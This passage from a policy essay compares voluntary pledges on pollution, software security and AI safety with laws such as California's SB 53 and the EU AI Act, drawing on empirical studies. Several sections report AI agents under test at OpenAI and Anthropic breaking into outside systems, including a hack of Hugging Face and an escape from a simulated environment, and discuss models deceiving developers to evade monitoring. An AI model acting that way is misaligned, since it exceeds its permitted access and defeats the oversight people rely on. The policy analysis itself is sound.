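By this measure, members were dirtier than non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by about two. Because the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, many members could probably have published reductions that looked impressive unless compared with those of non-members.

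The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real difference. The programme may also have led non-members to improve, for example by directing critics' attention to them, in which case comparing members with non-members would understate its benefits.

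Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly. They looked for reasons a company might join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. In their example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. Comparing such plants with similar plants owned by non-members comes closer to measuring the programme's own effect. The method fails if Dow uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, but the researchers found no sign of this in their statistical checks.

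In a working paper covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, a simple comparison suggested that plants owned by programme members released about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than other plants. After correcting for which companies had joined, the difference shrank to between 3% and 5% and could have been due to chance. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. The largest reduction in pollution within the 95% range was only 2%.

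The version that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and had worse results for the programme. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The size of the effect depends on the sample and method, but neither version showed that the programme reduced pollution on average.

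Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Their estimate from a second method was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The programme may have worked better on accidents because an explosion is conspicuous and expensive for the company that has it, whereas neighbours may never notice a routine release.

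### What outside certification changed

The industry responded to such findings by saying that the programme had changed. Its spokesman, Yosie, said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. The trade association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, also made outside certification of the management system compulsory. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007.

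A draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes how certification works. Accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company has to renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but they don't hold it to any particular level of emissions.

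In a draft of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna reported that members' emissions fell relative to other plants' after certification began. In the final version (2019), which used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, likewise found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

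Outside checks may still be useful despite these results. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Certification also came late to Responsible Care. By 2002, laws and regulations already covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

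Still, the results are a reason for caution about having auditors check AI companies' safety frameworks. An auditor can confirm that a company has a committee, a schedule of tests and a procedure for reviewing them, but these may not make its models safer.

The American Chemistry Council still advertises the programme by describing its members as four times safer than US manufacturing overall and three times safer than the chemical business as a whole. Both figures may be accurate, but the comparisons ignore selection, since large chemical companies with professional safety departments could have been safer than average before they joined.

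### The 33/50 programme

The EPA's own programme, 33/50, had a much clearer goal. Launched in 1991, it aimed to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, report that the agency invited 10,167 firms and only 1,294 joined, but those firms accounted for 58.8% of the releases in 1990.

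Members had to file a plan, and more than 82% of them set specific targets, although the EPA did not require numerical ones. Members faced no penalty for missing a target or dropping out. The agency offered publicity, certificates and some technical help.

National releases met the 50% reduction goal in 1994, a year early. Between 1990 and 1996, members' releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59.3%, compared with 42.9% for non-members. Even if the programme caused the whole gap of about 16 percentage points, members would probably have made most of their reductions without it. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, was also phasing out two of the chemicals, though these made up less than 15% of releases in 1988.

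Researchers disagree about how much of the gap the programme caused. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993. After correcting for selection, they found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in releases. It also raised firms' expected long-run profitability but reduced their current return on investment, which suggests that members were spending real money.

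Vidovic and Khanna studied invited firms in 19 industry groups and concluded that the decline from 1991 to 1995 was an independent trend (*Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, 2007). They covered more industries and years than the earlier study, but the main dispute is about how to treat that trend. According to Innes and Sam, Vidovic and Khanna argue that the 1999 result disappears once the analysis accounts for changes over time that affect every firm.

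A general trend can look like a programme's effect. In a hypothetical example, firms A and B each release 100 tonnes in the first year, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. A joins the programme in the third year and B never joins. The five annual figures for non-members average 92.2 tonnes, while the single figure for a member is 81. Comparing them without adjusting for the year would suggest that the programme cut releases by 12%, although both firms released the same amount every year.

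Controlling for the year removes this error, but it can also remove part of a real effect. The EPA also wrote to thousands of firms that never joined the programme, and some of those firms may have cut their releases in response. The analysis would count those cuts as part of the general trend.

Accounting for time does not settle the matter either, because Innes and Sam also did so, in a sample of 319 manufacturing firms, and still found that the programme reduced pollution. They also found that regulators rewarded members with less scrutiny. The EPA had officially promised "no relief from normal enforcement attention", but firms seem to have expected some. CISA does not inspect software makers' products, so it cannot offer similar relief to those that sign its pledge.

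The choice of comparison group matters just as much. The EPA counted a company as a member even if only one of its plants took part, so the other plants could benefit from membership without taking part. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, therefore compared plants within 197 member companies, setting those that had made their own commitment against those that had not. They found that participation made no difference. This design avoids comparing eager companies with reluctant ones. But if a company responded to the programme by changing its methods everywhere, both groups of plants would improve and the comparison would not show the effect.

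Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, found the opposite, that releases fell significantly faster among participants. The effect looked weaker when they used data on which firms, rather than which plants, had joined. An earlier version of their work, unlike Vidovic and Khanna's, included plants owned by companies outside the programme.

Together, these studies make a moderate effect plausible but far from certain, and they don't support crediting the programme with the whole 50% cut. The programme's results still look better than Responsible Care's. One difference is that 33/50 named the chemicals, the baseline and the dates. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) describes a review by Darnall and Sides that pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes and found disappointing results. Darnall partly blamed weak goals and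 said that specific, challenging goals lead to better performance.

### Which newer promises have comparable data

The inventory made it possible to test whether the two programmes worked, though it did not make either of them work. Companies had to report to it even if they declined to join a programme or had a bad year. Figures that companies report voluntarily are less reliable. Vidovic and Khanna cite research by Kim and Lyon, who found that companies reported greenhouse gas reductions to the US government selectively when reporting was optional.

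Compulsory data have faults too. Plants estimate their own releases, and small plants don't have to report. Each plant also reports to the inventory how its output has changed since the previous year. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that a plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

None of the software and AI promises has a record as good as this, but some come closer than others.

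| Promise | Closest public record | Does it cover companies that did not sign? | Who decides what it contains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label CVE records accurately (CISA's pledge) | CVE records | Yes | Often the software maker |
| Reduce a vulnerability class (CISA's pledge) | CVE records and the KEV catalog | Yes | Often the maker for CVE records, CISA for the catalog |
| Reduce default passwords (CISA's pledge) | Signatories' own accounts | No | The signatory |
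| Publish a safety framework (Seoul commitments) | The frameworks themselves | Yes, if they publish one | The developer |
| Keep severe risks below a threshold (Seoul commitments) | Developers' risk reports | Only if they publish one | The developer |

The labels on CVE records are the closest match, because they cover both signatories and non-signatories, including in the years before the pledge. But they measure how well companies document flaws rather than how many flaws remain.

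Outsiders have no shared record of how dangerous AI models are that covers every developer and starts before the voluntary commitments. Compulsory reporting could create one for countable incidents, but not for hidden misalignment, which has no measure equivalent to a chemical plant's pounds of emissions.

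## Laws that turn promises into duties

Governments have passed laws requiring several practices that software makers and AI developers first promised voluntarily. These laws also apply to companies that never signed a voluntary commitment, and any company that breaks them can be fined. Most of the laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but their wording already shows which promises are easy to turn into law.

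### Passwords, patches and disclosure policies

The security rules in the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act took effect on 29 April 2024, nine days before CISA launched its pledge. They cover consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network, such as cameras and smart speakers. Makers must give each device its own password or have the user set one. They must also tell buyers how to report security flaws and how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

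Suppose a company sells 100 products with default passwords and fixes 20 of them in a year. It has made measurable progress, so it has kept its CISA pledge. If those products were consumer devices in the UK, it still could not legally sell the other 80.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, whether for homes or businesses. It leaves out most stand-alone cloud services, which the pledge includes. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. The duties on patching and disclosure policies begin on 11 December 2027. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

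| Practice | What signatories of CISA's pledge promise | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Default passwords | Measurable progress towards reducing them | UK: none on consumer devices |
| Security patches | Actions to measurably increase installation | EU: free security updates, normally for at least five years, and automatic by default where that suits the product |
| Vulnerability disclosure | A public policy with four set terms | EU: a policy on coordinated disclosure and a contact address for reports |

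The pledge is stricter than the EU act in one respect, because only the pledge explicitly calls for legal protection for researchers who report flaws in good faith.

The laws and the pledge also cover different products, so comparing default passwords in British cameras with those in American business software would not show whether laws work better than pledges. Rules for cameras are easier to enforce, though, because an inspector can buy one and try the password.

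### Disclosure programmes in Germany

Companies may also change their behaviour before a law applies to them. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) examined the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, in spring 2023 and again in January 2025. The number with a formal disclosure programme rose from 19 to 29. The number with a security.txt file, a website file that gives researchers contact details, rose from 10 to 35. The number with neither fell from 20 to three.

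None of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties for manufacturers applied by January 2025, and Germany had not yet written NIS2, a wider EU directive on organisations' cybersecurity, into national law. If the new laws caused the rise, the companies must have acted in anticipation, as some probably did. Two of the eight companies that answered the researchers' questionnaires named legal compliance as a benefit of having a programme. One of the two had put up a security.txt file as a quick first step while it built the rest of the programme.

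But the study can't show that law was the main cause, because it has no comparison group of similar companies that the laws didn't cover. The security.txt format only became a standard in 2022, so the files might have spread without the laws. The researchers also accept that they may have raised awareness themselves by repeatedly contacting the companies in 2023 to ask about their programmes. Eight replies are too few to settle the question, and companies that take disclosure seriously were perhaps more likely to reply.

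The study also counts policies and contact files. It does not measure whether the companies' products or websites became safer.

### California: a fine for breaking your own framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the state enforce a developer's own safety framework. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

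The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The law does not set the thresholds or require any particular test. A developer could presumably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it consults them when appropriate.

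The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises quarterly tests and misses a quarter in which it was running three models, it might have committed one violation or three.

A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the Seoul commitments kept a similar right. A developer that expects to break a promise can therefore rewrite it first and avoid the fine.

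The $1 million fine is small for companies of this size, equal to 0.005% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits and set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million in computing, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and then $60 million. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 as well.

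### New York, Illinois and the federal government

In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which is due to apply from January 2027. It follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

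In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' laws stand unless Congress or a court sets them aside. Under its own terms, SB 53 gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.

The uncertainty affects more than the three states. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices will influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

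### The EU: a voluntary code for a compulsory duty

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them against theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. It leaves some of the detail of how to do this to a code of practice. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

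A developer can show that it complies with the Act by signing the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories have to give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, so they have less freedom over its contents than they do in California. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance in some other way.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in turnover would face a maximum fine of $600 million.

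The first cases concern the summer's break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October, according to Euronews, as cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. CISA has no power to demand such information from signatories of its pledge.

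By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

The Act may not cover the incidents at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that accidentally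 escapes from a simulated environment does not fit that definition well.

### Whether the laws reach hidden defects

Laws work well against defects that the maker can see and an inspector can check. The UK's password rule is the best example because it bans the defect itself.

Memory-safety bugs are harder to regulate. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities and must fix those that turn up later, but the Act can't ban the ones nobody has found. Because the maker has to repair them for years, these bugs cost it money as well as its customers, which gives it a financial reason to write code with fewer of them. Whether this incentive is strong enough will not be known until some years after 2027.

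When a model's misalignment is hidden, the laws mostly enforce procedures. California can fine a developer for skipping a test it promised to run, but not for running a test that misses the misalignment. The European Commission can run its own evaluation of a model, but it has no better test for hidden misalignment than the developer has.

These laws can still reveal what a company knows but has not disclosed. SB 53 protects employees who work on severe safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general. A developer that redacts a required document must describe and justify the redaction where it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. If the software industry had had such rules, CISA could have learned why so many signatories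 never reported.

However, much of this information will not be public. California keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The Toxics Release Inventory, by contrast, lets outsiders compare individual plants.

The laws can also fail to cover a publicly visible incident. SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, and *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames the law's computing threshold for the gap, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. A commenter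 in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that the largest models could still have used more.

Lowering the threshold would not be enough. Under SB 53, developers have to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

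An agent that breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody meets none of the first three definitions. It meets the fourth only if it deceived its own developer and the danger was severe enough. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to covering this case, since it treats a serious cyberattack involving a model as an incident in itself and gives signatories five days to report it.

### The incentive to promise less

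When a promise becomes legally binding, a company has a reason to make it vaguer. Under SB 53, California could fine a developer that missed a testing deadline in its framework by three days, as Anthropic did in 2024, but a less careful rival that had promised only to test "periodically" would not face that risk.

Some developers weakened their frameworks around the time SB 53 became law, but the timing doesn't show that the law caused the changes. xAI removed its capability thresholds before Newsom signed the bill. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it cited competition as the reason. Public explanations may omit legal advice, so the law could still have influenced these decisions.

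Companies can also keep a more ambitious voluntary policy alongside the framework the law requires, as Anthropic does. This lets them continue making demanding promises without being fined for every lapse, but the law may not enforce the promises readers care about most.

SB 53 limits what a developer can claim about either document. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, wherever they appear, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law has no similar exception for a developer that breaks its own framework by honest mistake, although the severity of the breach affects the fine.

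A better design would fine companies for falling below a legal minimum and be more lenient when they break promises that go beyond it, especially if they disclose the lapse themselves. The EU's code partly works this way because it sets criteria for what a framework must contain. Those criteria still leave much to judgement, and the level of the minimum will become clear only after some enforcement decisions.

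### When a broken promise counts as deception

Consumer protection law can also turn promises into duties, and it does not depend on any AI statute. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a business practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. In 2020 it brought a case against the video-call company Zoom, which had advertised end-to-end encryption while holding keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. Customers could not see this defect. Zoom settled by agreeing to improve its security programme.

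Zoom made a false claim about its existing product. A broken pledge is harder to prosecute, because a company can make a promise sincerely and still fail to keep it. The regulator would have to show that the company never meant to keep the pledge, or that it still claimed to be following it after it had stopped. The good-faith wording of CISA's pledge makes this even harder, but it would not protect a signatory that lied about its progress.

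Deception law discourages inaccurate reports, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to stay silent, unless some other rule requires them to report. A signatory that publishes a figure for its default passwords has made a statement that could be false, a risk it can avoid by publishing nothing.

California is now testing the idea on an AI developer. The California Attorney General's Office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August. In September, it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had served a subpoena on OpenAI. It sued the company in mid-November, alleging in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

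AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, and CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the suit blames the hack on a lack of safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations. Public nuisance and deception are much older legal ideas than SB 53, so the state may not need its AI law to cover the incident. If the state wins on deception, developers will have a strong reason to check their safety claims before publishing them, and perhaps to publish fewer.

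### The argument over further laws

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also proposed a federal law that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training runs, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

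Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to suit themselves. The charge is plausible in general. A large developer can pay for a compliance department and withstand a 90-day delay more easily than a start-up can, and a company that helps write the rules may favour ones it already follows.

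The charge of regulatory capture fits some proposals better than others. SB 53 exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, which protects most start-ups. Anthropic has also proposed lowering the computing threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because it trains its models more efficiently. This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't check it by comparing the developers' training figures. But if the rule would mainly burden Anthropic, it is unlikely to be an attempt at regulatory capture.

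OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A sceptic could see this as an attempt to influence rules that were coming anyway, but one would also expect it from a company that had learned something from the incident.

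Industry's best argument for flexibility is that legislators cannot predict what will matter. California's experience supports this argument, since some leading models fell below the law's computing threshold within about a year of its passage. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses an alternative, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. But pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model learns in that later training, including much of its skill at science and coding, so a law that relied on it could become outdated in the same way. This is a good reason to let a regulator update technical definitions quickly, but a weaker reason to have no law, because voluntary frameworks have also changed quickly, often by becoming looser.

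Under SB 53, a state department will recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

Companies that try to slow AI development together without a law also risk antitrust suits. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade but allows rivals to make the same decision independently. The subscribers will therefore need evidence of an agreement, and public statements of support are weak evidence of one.

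Developers' plans for pacing AI development come close to this line. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which each company would individually adopt "common limits" and commit not to exceed them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Whether companies adopt the limits individually may matter a good deal in court. CISA's pledge carries much less of this risk because its signatories promise better products and do not agree to delay any.

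Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A statutory waiting period would avoid much of the antitrust difficulty, because a company that delays a model to obey the law doesn't need an agreement with its rivals.
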